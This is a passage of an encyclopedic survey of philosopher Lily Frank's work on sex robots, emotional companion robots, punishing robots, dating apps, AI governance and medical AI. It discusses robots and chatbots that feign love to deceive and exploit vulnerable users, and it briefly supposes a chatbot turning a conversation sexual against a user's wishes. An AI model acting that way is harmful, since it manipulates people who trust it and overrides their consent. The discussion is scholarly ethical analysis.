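Some feminist scholars also think consent is too low a standard for sex between people. They argue that sex should be freely wanted, or that partners should openly discuss it beforehand. A robot built to say yes would meet the standard of consent but teach its owner nothing about freely wanted sex or open discussion.

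### Moral status, and the human's consent

In *Is Sex With Robots Rape?* (2017), Romy Eskens poses a puzzle. Sex without consent is wrong with a human or an animal but seems permissible with a robot, and it is surprisingly hard to say why. In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Eskens rejects the explanation that robots are artificial. If being artificial lowered moral standing, a person with a prosthesis or a 3D-printed organ would matter less. Explaining the difference by saying that robots are not alive would imply that life itself has value, including the life of every bacterium.

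Eskens answers that the difference lies in moral status, meaning whether something matters morally for its own sake. This makes much of the discussion of robot consent unnecessary, because a robot has the right to refuse if and only if it has moral status, whether or not anyone has made it an electronic person. Frank and Nyholm's point about setting an example still holds, since it depends on the effects on humans.

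Levy asks instead how a robot could tell whether a *person* consents. He proposes giving robots a huge collection of sexual scripts, which are standard sequences of events like the one people follow in a restaurant, so they can work out what a partner's words and gestures mean. But a robot that learned from one of the scripts he cites, which researchers built from survey answers, would treat a refusal as a normal step on the way to sex. In that script, the woman protests, the man persuades her, and she nods or says "Okay".

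Levy thinks human reviewers could screen the scripts. If a robot forced itself on someone anyway, he would normally class this as an accident and have the robot's insurers pay compensation. *Touching at a Distance* rightly calls this the most worrying part of Levy's proposal. Insurance is reasonable when a robot drops a vase, but a company that sells a machine designed to seek sex has accepted a foreseeable risk of assault, and courts should be able to examine that decision.

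Levy and his critics mostly discuss robots that nobody has built. Janna van Grunsven, a philosopher of technology, argues that people are already shaping the future of humanoid robots, partly through how they discuss sex robots. She counts Frank and Nyholm among the writers who have usefully questioned the promise that sex robots will be "good companions". Still, debating robots that deliberate and fall in love can make them seem closer to being built than they are.

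Van Grunsven and Aimee van Wynsberghe had also argued that the debate neglected robots' bodies. Human bodies are expressive and have boundaries that other people encounter. An uneasy person tenses up or pulls away, often before saying anything. Sex robots have a limited range of expression and lack these boundaries, which van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe think could do harm but might also help some people. Their argument is a useful corrective to *Robot sex and consent*, because people learn much about a partner's willingness from bodily signals.

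### Robots that only seem to love

In "It Loves Me, It Loves Me Not" (2019), Nyholm and Frank turned to how developers were already using facial expressions, humanlike skin and conversation to encourage emotional attachment to robots. People readily attribute feelings to objects, so owners can believe a robot loves them even if it does not.

Nyholm and Frank discuss three concerns about this: designers may exploit emotionally vulnerable users, users may be deceived, and a relationship with a robot may get in the way of a more meaningful one with a human. They conclude that developers should respect the ethical limits these concerns suggest, not that nobody should build such robots.

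The concern about exploitation has some experimental support. In a study described in Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot*, people could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds, they chose the boring task. They presumably knew that the robot was not suffering, so telling users so may not be enough to protect them. The researcher, Wieringa, imagines a company selling a virtual pet that its owner must pay to feed, and wants governments to regulate when robots and chatbots may express emotions.

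The worry about lost relationships is harder to assess, because the loss depends on what relationships the user would otherwise have. Someone who stops seeing friends to stay home with a robot has lost something. For someone who has been alone for years, the robot may replace very little, although it might also reduce their desire to look for anyone else.

Nyholm and Frank returned to the subject with Cindy Friedman in a 2023 chapter on "emotional embodiment" in humanoid sex and love robots. Human emotions involve the body, as when a frightened person's heart races or a happy person's face and posture change. A robot's motors can produce a smile without any feeling behind it. A more expressive body would therefore answer part of van Grunsven's complaint but also make the deception more convincing.

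### Blaming and punishing a robot

Frank also worked with psychologists and designers at TU/e on how people react when a robot does something wrong. She co-supervised Minha Lee's dissertation, *Interactional Morality* (2021), and that year the two published three experiments with other colleagues. *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) used a small humanoid robot called Nao, which told participants a story in which it was inspecting the rails in a coal mine and saw a runaway train with four miners on board. It could have switched the train to a side track, where one miner would have died instead, but it did nothing and the four died.

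For about half the participants, the robot reported this flatly. For the others, it said it felt guilty and ashamed, lowered its head and showed blue light in its eyes. In the online studies, 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched the robot on video. Another 106 people sat alone with it in a lab at TU/e while experimenters controlled it from another room.

Participants rated how much blame and punishment the robot deserved, from 1 to 7. They also rated its agency, or ability to think and plan, and its "patiency", or capacity to feel. The apologetic robot scored higher than the flat one on both. Among the Americans, it averaged 5.08 for agency, against 3.95 for the flat robot, and 4.06 for patiency, against 2.72.

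The paper's title is misleading, because in both online studies people assigned slightly *more* blame than punishment:

| Online study | Average blame for the deaths | Average punishment for the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 3.13 | 2.64 |
| Dutch | 2.59 | 2.18 |

Lee and colleagues found that the robot's perceived mind was a statistically significant predictor of the punishment ratings but not of the blame ratings. This contrast is shaky, because the American result for blame only just missed significance and became significant in a further analysis that accounted for whether participants would have flipped the switch themselves.

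Lee and colleagues suggest, based on a pattern in the Dutch answers, that people may punish a robot because it seems unable to feel. In the further American analysis, however, robots that seemed more capable of feeling received more punishment, so the explanation is at best a hypothesis.

In the lab, perceived mind predicted neither blame nor punishment. Lee and colleagues describe these participants as unwilling to blame or punish, but this result does not show that their ratings were low. They suggest that people who had met the experimenters felt less anonymous. The groups also differed in other ways, such as how many people would have flipped the switch (about 67% in the lab, compared with 35% of the Americans and 25% of the Dutch online).

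*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) reports a much larger experiment in which people did want to punish machines, but less than they wanted to punish humans who did the same thing (1.42 against 2.41 on the same scale). *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) reports that people blame an AI more when they perceive a mind in it, which the 2021 experiments had failed to establish.

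Lee and colleagues connect their results with what Danaher calls the retribution gap. An autonomous machine may cause harm for which no human is a suitable target of punishment, and angry victims may then scapegoat the robot. Lee and colleagues suggest that artificial remorse might comfort these victims. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with Nyholm and Frank's concern about deception. A negligent manufacturer would also benefit if the robot apologised in its place.

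### Dating apps

Frank's work on dating technology, mostly with Klincewicz, applies some of the same ideas to relationships between humans. In *The Moral Rights and Wrongs of Online Dating and HookUps*, Frank and Klincewicz (2022) use the idea of loving a particular person to explain what is wrong with catfishing, or deceiving someone online with a false identity. The victim may feel a real connection for months, then discover that the shared history behind it was false. They also argue that sending an unsolicited sexual image involves the recipient in a sexual activity without consent. In *The Ethics of Matching*, Klincewicz, Frank and Jane compare apps such as Tinder to slot machines, with the stream of profiles as the reel, a swipe as the bet and a match as the payout. An app that found everyone a lasting partner would lose its customers, so its owners profit from keeping people playing.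 Klincewicz and colleagues are most interested in "soft impacts", or changes in values and practices, such as learning to see possible partners as goods in a market. They also credit the apps with helping people who struggle to meet partners, including members of minorities who feel unsafe approaching strangers, and suggest that designers build in better values from the start.

### Companions without bodies

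Sex robots are still far from what Frank and Nyholm imagined. In September 2025 RealDoll was advertising dolls with an "AI-controlled head" that would learn about their owners and adapt to them, as Bongers reported in *Why smart sex robots are far from harmless* (2025). Rigotti told Bongers that the lack of regulation was "extremely problematic", since owners can have the robots act out a rape. But these robots are expensive, and *Sexual Interaction in Digital Contexts and Its Implications for Sexual Health* (2021) found only a small community of early users. Companion chatbots need no motors or artificial skin, so anyone with a phone can try one, and they improve as language models do.

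The 2019 concerns about vulnerability, deception and lost relationships apply to these chatbots with little change. Frank later considered conversational agents in mental healthcare too. Wieringa's virtual pet, whose food costs money, is similar to a companion chatbot that becomes more affectionate when the user pays for a subscription.

The requirements for being a lover can also be applied to chatbots. A chatbot can remember a user's stories and jokes, which looks like valuing that particular person, although the same model may be doing this with many other users. Commitment is a harder requirement to meet, because the company can change the chatbot's personality or close the service at any time.

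The arguments about bodies mostly do not apply to chatbots, which have no bodies and so cannot pull away or physically assault anyone. Sparrow's worry about acting out rape still applies to sexual role-play in text, though such role-play is closer to written fiction. Levy's question about the human's consent also matters, because a chatbot can turn a conversation sexual when the user does not want it to. It can avoid this by asking the user, without needing a library of scripts.

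## Disruptive technologies, digital health and AI governance, 2019 to 2026

Until 2019 Frank mostly wrote about particular technologies, such as sex robots and drugs that increase empathy. She then joined Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a ten-year Dutch research programme in which philosophers study how technology changes morality as a whole. The government awarded the programme €17.9 million in 2019. According to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*, ESDiT was the first philosophy project to win money from the Gravitation scheme, which funds large research collaborations. Researchers at the universities of Twente, Delft, Utrecht and Eindhoven run it with colleagues from Wageningen, Leiden and University Medical Center Utrecht.

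Official pages give different dates for the programme. Delft University of Technology's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* and AcademicTransfer's *Research Programme Manager*, an advertisement for a job in the programme, give 2020 to 2029. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT)* gives 2019 to 2028.

A socially disruptive technology unsettles norms, concepts or institutions enough to require new thinking about them. This is a particular problem for ethicists because a question such as who is responsible for a robot's actions relies on a concept of responsibility that robots may be making less clear. Philip Brey, who led the grant application, said that researchers must update such concepts before using them to study technology. That order cannot be quite right, since people need some existing values to tell a good revision from a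 bad one. They have to revise a few concepts at a time while relying on the rest.

Frank belongs to the programme's Eindhoven team. She and seven others edited its introductory textbook, published in 2023. According to Utrecht University's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, the book shows how technologies can disrupt both societies and concepts. Frank and Julia Hermann were lead authors of the chapter on artificial wombs, another of Frank's long-running interests. A device that took over partway through a pregnancy would contain something that had left its mother's body but was still developing as a fetus does. Law and medicine treat birth as a clear line, so people would have to decide whether it had been born. The device could also make it possible to end a pregnancy without ending the life of the fetus, whereas abortion now does both.

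### How the pill changed sexual morality

In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022), Frank and eight co-authors look at how technology has changed morality in the past. They define a technomoral revolution as a radical change in a society's morally significant practices in which technology plays a noteworthy role. Frank contributed substantially to the case of contraceptives, the "pills" of the title.

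Before the change, much of Western society thought sex belonged in marriage and was closely tied to having children. Chastity was an important virtue, especially for women. The contraceptive pill became available in the early 1960s, when about 30 million people worldwide used some form of contraceptive technology. By the mid-1990s, about 900 million did. The share of Americans who thought sex before marriage was "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s.

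The pill let women have sex with little risk of pregnancy and without depending on a man's cooperation, an option they had largely lacked. As more people used it, it became harder to maintain that sex is legitimate only because it can produce children. An argument against homosexuality also lost support because it depended on the same premise. Morality also influenced the technology. Margaret Sanger founded the American Birth Control League in 1921, and in the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for research that led to the pill.

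This account of how the pill could have changed people's values is plausible, but it is difficult to tell how much the pill did change them. Women were also entering the workforce, and sexual norms had already changed radically in the 1920s (though some scholars credit earlier contraceptives with that change). Hopster and colleagues say only that the later revolution would have been difficult without contraceptive technology. They have better statistical evidence about ploughs. Societies that traditionally farmed with ploughs have less equal gender norms today than those that used hoes and digging sticks, even after researchers allow for income, religion and many other factors. But nobody knows what the norms were before the plough arrived, so there may not have been a revolution.

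Hopster and colleagues avoid calling any of these changes progress, and they note that the pill has side effects and often leaves women with sole responsibility for contraception. Their account adds to Frank's 2019 paper on moral technologies. The devices in her moral Shangri-La help people live up to values they already have, whereas the pill helped to change people's values. Its designers could not have built the right values into it, because people still disagreed about what those were.

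### Risk and disruption in AI governance

In *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* (Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues, 2025), Frank and seven co-authors propose that governments look in advance for ways a technology could change people's values. Once those values have changed, it is often too late to ask whether people wanted the change. Frank and her co-authors support the European Union's AI Act but think it needs to be supplemented.

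The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages, beginning with its bans in February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and sorts uses of AI into four levels:

- Unacceptable uses are illegal. They include collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
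- High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, have to meet strict requirements.
- Limited-risk uses mainly carry duties of transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.
- Minimal-risk uses have few or no special obligations.

Marchiori and colleagues think this works well for "hard impacts", which are direct, measurable harms such as pollution or injury. It works less well for "soft impacts", the changes in values and practices that Frank and Klincewicz had looked for in dating apps. Smartphones, for example, changed how quickly people expect a reply to a message. An official in 2005 could hardly have estimated the probability and severity of this change, and it is unclear whether it counts as harm.

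The Act is broader than this contrast suggests, because its idea of harm explicitly includes psychological and societal harm. What it lacks is a way to deal with changes that may be good, bad or both. Marchiori and colleagues therefore use "disruptive" as a neutral word, and propose eight dimensions for assessing how disruptive a technology is. One of their examples is the challenge that generative AI poses to authorship. They do not work through it dimension by dimension, but it is a good test of the approach:

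| Dimension | What to ask | Generative AI and authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Does it affect basic beliefs, concepts or institutions? | Readers usually assume that a person meant what a text says and can answer for it. |
| Breadth | How many areas of society does it affect? | Publishing, schools, journalism, science and the arts all depend on knowing who wrote what. |
| Valence | What feelings does it produce, good or bad? | It delights people who struggle to write and dismays many who write for a living. |
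| Ethical significance | Does it raise direct moral concerns? | Students can cheat, and companies train models on work without asking its authors. |
| Uncertainty | Are the facts or the right standards unclear? | People disagree about how much someone must contribute to count as an author. |
| Pace | How fast is the change, and how urgent is a response? | Teachers had to rethink homework within months of ChatGPT's release. |
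| Irreversibility | Will the effects be hard to undo? | A school can change its rules back, but adults who never learned to write well will find it harder to catch up. |
| Differential impact | Does it affect some groups more than others? | Freelance illustrators and translators have more to lose than famous novelists. |

The effects also depend on how prepared a society is. A university that already holds oral exams will have less trouble with AI-written essays than one that grades only homework. Marchiori and colleagues treat preparedness as influencing all the dimensions, through institutions, rules and public awareness.

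### What would a regulator do differently?

The table shows that authorship deserves attention, but not how a regulator should respond. The Act already requires AI companies to mark synthetic content and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. It does not define who counts as an author, and Marchiori and colleagues do not think it should. They say that soft impacts are often too uncertain for legislation, and suggest creating new institutions, encouraging some norms over others, and holding public debates. For example, a culture ministry could bring writers, teachers and publishers together to agree on what AI help authors should disclose, then review the agreement every two years.

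This would be useful, but a ministry could do it without measuring disruptiveness. Marchiori and colleagues also propose using the assessment to decide which technologies to discuss first, and it matters more for that purpose. It might identify a technology that is unlikely to injure anyone but is changing many parts of life at once. Marchiori and colleagues say little about who should carry out the assessment, or what should happen if the public debate ends in disagreement.

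They also suggest placing technologies on a scale from minimally to maximally disruptive, on which several mild disruptions can add up to a severe one. They illustrate this with three sets of scores that they call speculative. Social scoring, in which an AI rates people on their behaviour, scores high on seven dimensions, medium on one and low on one, a total of nine scores although there are only eight dimensions. Recruitment software scores high on five, medium on one and low on two.

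The miscount is minor, but there are more serious reasons not to add up the dimensions. The dimensions overlap, as Marchiori and colleagues acknowledge. Fast change often creates uncertainty, for instance, so a total would partly count the same problem twice. This overlap is harmless in a list of questions but distorts a score. Valence also does not fit a low-to-high scale, because a technology everyone loves and one everyone hates would both score high. And if disruption can be good, a high total cannot explain why governments should regulate social scoring more strictly than recruitment, which is how Marchiori and colleagues use the scores.

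Their remaining example is AI that assesses students in higher education. They mistakenly say that the Act has no mandatory rules for it, which would mean that the moderate scores they give it reveal something the Act overlooks. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes at every level of education. A companion chatbot would have been a better example, because it could change what people expect from friends and lovers, yet the Act mainly requires its provider to tell users that it is a machine.

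Marchiori and colleagues describe the dimensions as a starting point that others can revise. The approach is most convincing if officials answer the eight questions in words, because a minister would learn much more from a written answer about authorship than from the phrase "moderately disruptive".

### Who counts as an AI ethicist?

In *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics* (2024), Frank and Klincewicz argue that confusion about whom governments should ask for ethical advice on AI makes ethics easy to misuse, and that this confusion begins with what AI ethics is. A hospital ventilator runs on electricity, but nobody thinks decisions about when to switch it off belong to "electricity ethics". Similarly, if police should not try to predict who will reoffend, it makes no difference whether they use machine learning or a magic eight ball. Frank and Klincewicz therefore argue that ethicists should have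 to show that a problem really concerns AI.

Getting this wrong matters because time spent on AI ethics can't be spent on other problems. Frank and Klincewicz mention a 2023 open letter whose signatories called for a pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether people should automate away all jobs. They reply that globalisation, weakly regulated capitalism and older kinds of automation also eliminate jobs, and they think poverty and climate change are arguably more important than AI. They wrote this in 2023, and AI has since become so much more capable that the comparison is now harder to make. An AI that could do most office work would also threaten jobs in a different way from a factory moving abroad.

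Frank and Klincewicz's account of the abuses has lasted better. In "ethics shopping", an organisation collects expert opinions and uses the ones that support what it already planned to do. They suspect the British government of this, because in 2023 it closed its data ethics advisory board and said it preferred to choose advisers from a pool as needed. "Bluewashing" in AI is like a polluter sponsoring green events. A company might set up an ethics committee that praises transparency in public but has no power to stop harmful projects. Companies can also move questionable research to countries with weaker rules, which they call "ethics dumping".

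As a remedy, they propose a strict standard of expertise, under which AI ethicists should have doctoral-level training in moral philosophy, publications in respected venues, a place in the profession and a good knowledge of AI. This would stop a company from giving a publicist the title of ethicist. It would do much less about ethics shopping, since philosophers with doctorates disagree widely and a minister can easily find one who agrees with the government. An advisory board with a fixed membership, published advice and a right to a reply would protect better, even if some of its members were not philosophers.

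Frank and Klincewicz worry that their standard would exclude people whom AI harms. More than 80% of people who earn philosophy doctorates in the United States are white, while predictive policing may affect other groups most. They want affected communities to take part in the discussion. But this does not settle what happens when the community and the experts disagree. That question is especially difficult for Frank, because she argued in 2018 that there is no agreed method for discovering moral facts.

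### Doctors who cannot explain the machine

Klincewicz and Frank (2019), in *Consequences of unexplainable machine learning for the notions of a trusted doctor*, ask whether doctors can still fulfil their duties to the patients they advise if they rely on software that nobody fully understands. Machine-learning models find patterns in large amounts of data, and the most accurate models are often the hardest to interpret.

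Klincewicz and Frank argue that a patient cannot give informed consent to an operation if the doctor cannot explain a model's prediction about it. For example, a model may predict a 30% chance of success, and the doctor may not know why the chance is so low. She could offer the reasons she would have had for the same prediction, but they argue that this may mislead the patient, since the model may have used quite different ones. They also expect that doctors who cannot explain their recommendations will gradually lose the trust and legal authority that people now give them.

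American law has two standards for what a doctor must disclose, one based on what an average patient would want to know and the other on what doctors normally tell patients. The second can allow doctors to withhold a lot. Klincewicz and Frank cite a 1961 study which found that the vast majority of doctors routinely hid cancer diagnoses from patients. If all doctors came to use opaque software without discussing it with patients, the second standard might permit that too.

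The argument about consent sets too high a standard, however. Doctors do not fully understand how general anaesthetics work, yet patients can consent to them because doctors know the risks and benefits from long experience. A well-tested model could be reliable in the same way. *Rethinking explainability* (2022) goes further, arguing that opaque AI raises no new concern for the meeting between doctor and patient, and that explanations matter more to doctors than to patients. Doctors need some idea of how a model works to notice when it has gone wrong, but patients sometimes need one too. For example, a patient who would rather live for a shorter time at home than a longer time in hospital has to know whether a recommendation assumes that he wants to live as long as possible.

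Klincewicz and Frank discuss three approaches to the problem. The first is to develop better ways of explaining a model's output, for example by removing parts of a scan to see which most affect the diagnosis. This method works only for images, and two models that perform identically may yield different explanations. Language models have since made the problem more confusing, because they readily generate plain-language explanations that need not match how they produced the diagnosis.

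Another option is to ban opaque models where they would undermine consent or the relationship between doctor and patient. Klincewicz and Frank would allow a model that predicts early Alzheimer's disease to be used to encourage people to see a doctor, but would not let the doctor use it in the diagnosis. This is hard to put into practice, since the patient will presumably tell the doctor that she came because of the prediction. The last option is to change the legal standards so that doctors don't have to explain what they cannot, but must warn patients about possible bias.

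Klincewicz and Frank argue that such warnings create a dilemma, because telling patients about bias reduces their trust and hiding it is dishonest. The dilemma is easier to resolve than they suggest. Patients should trust a model less if it works badly for them, and a doctor who tells them so gives them more reason to trust the doctor.

### Empowerment, and therapy by chatbot

Frank's earlier programme on apps for behaviour change had examined how users could trust and consent to them. Nickel, Loosman and colleagues (2023), including Frank, took up the hope that health technology, which many people use without a doctor, would empower people. In health promotion, empowerment often means the process of gaining more control over one's health-related quality of life. The 2023 paper, on justice and empowerment through digital health, considers both the ethical challenges and the opportunities.

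De Proost and Grey replied that the paper should have embraced relational autonomy and the capability approach. Relational autonomy is the view that people's ability to run their own lives depends on their relationships and social circumstances. The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen, judges people's situation by what they are really able to do and be. Both ideas draw attention to things that a list of an app's features would leave out. For example, a diabetes app gives little control to someone who cannot afford the recommended food, and it may help another user mostly because her sister can see the readings and calls when they look bad.

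In *Digital Health Empowerment, Autonomy, and the Capability Approach*, Nickel, Loosman and colleagues (2024) separate two versions of the criticism. They are fairly open to welcoming these ideas in an account of empowerment, although they do not think the ideas are free of problems. They disagree that the ideas should *define* empowerment.

The distinction is sensible. Patients, engineers and health officials can agree that an app has given people more control without agreeing on a theory of autonomy, and requiring one would cut short many useful discussions. But a broad definition also makes it easier for a company to call its product empowering. An app that gets people to walk more by sending constant reminders may improve their health while giving them less control over their day. Whether it has empowered them depends on what kind of control matters, and De Proost and Grey at least offer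 an answer to that question.

Mental healthcare makes the question more pressing, because an illness can affect a person's ability to judge whether a treatment is helping. Frank has worked on this with engineers and psychologists. In 2022 she and colleagues in Eindhoven and elsewhere evaluated whether personalised treatment goals affected how people with severe mental illness engaged with a health app. In 2025 she, Klincewicz, Arthur Herbener and Malene Damholdt published a critical discussion of how mental health services might introduce conversational agents, such as chatbots, and the possible consequences.

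Much depends on whether the chatbot works alongside a therapist or replaces one. A therapist who reads the conversations can notice that a patient is getting worse, and has a professional duty to act and to maintain confidentiality. A chatbot on its own has no such duties, so the patient depends on the company's policies and the law. Nyholm and Frank's worry about love robots also applies here, since a lonely patient may believe that the chatbot cares. But for someone who has been on a waiting list for six months, the chatbot only has to be safe and better than nothing, which is a much lower standard than a health service should accept for everyone.

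### Current post and projects

Frank is still an assistant professor at Eindhoven, and TU/e also lists her as a senior researcher at the 4TU Center for Ethics and Technology, which connects the four Dutch technical universities. She continues to study reproduction as well as AI. Her research on reproduction covers abortion and the artificial womb, according to Utrecht University's page about her.

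She is the ethics officer of a six-year project that uses AI to develop products for people with dementia, based on what they want or need. Those wishes can be hard to identify. For example, someone who always valued privacy may now be happiest with a device that lets her daughter check on her, and the designers have to decide whether to follow her earlier preference or her present one.

Another project, with the Technical University of Munich, studies health information and misinformation on TikTok. Researchers from medicine, ethics and computational social science want to know how, when and why young adults come across it. They plan to collect data on what users see and do, analyse health videos, and hold focus groups about which content people find reliable. They will also use simulated users, or "digital twins", to test how watching a misleading video changes what TikTok recommends next,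 which avoids showing more misinformation to real young people. Because simulations cannot show how the videos affect viewers' beliefs and health decisions, the researchers will need the focus groups to study those effects.
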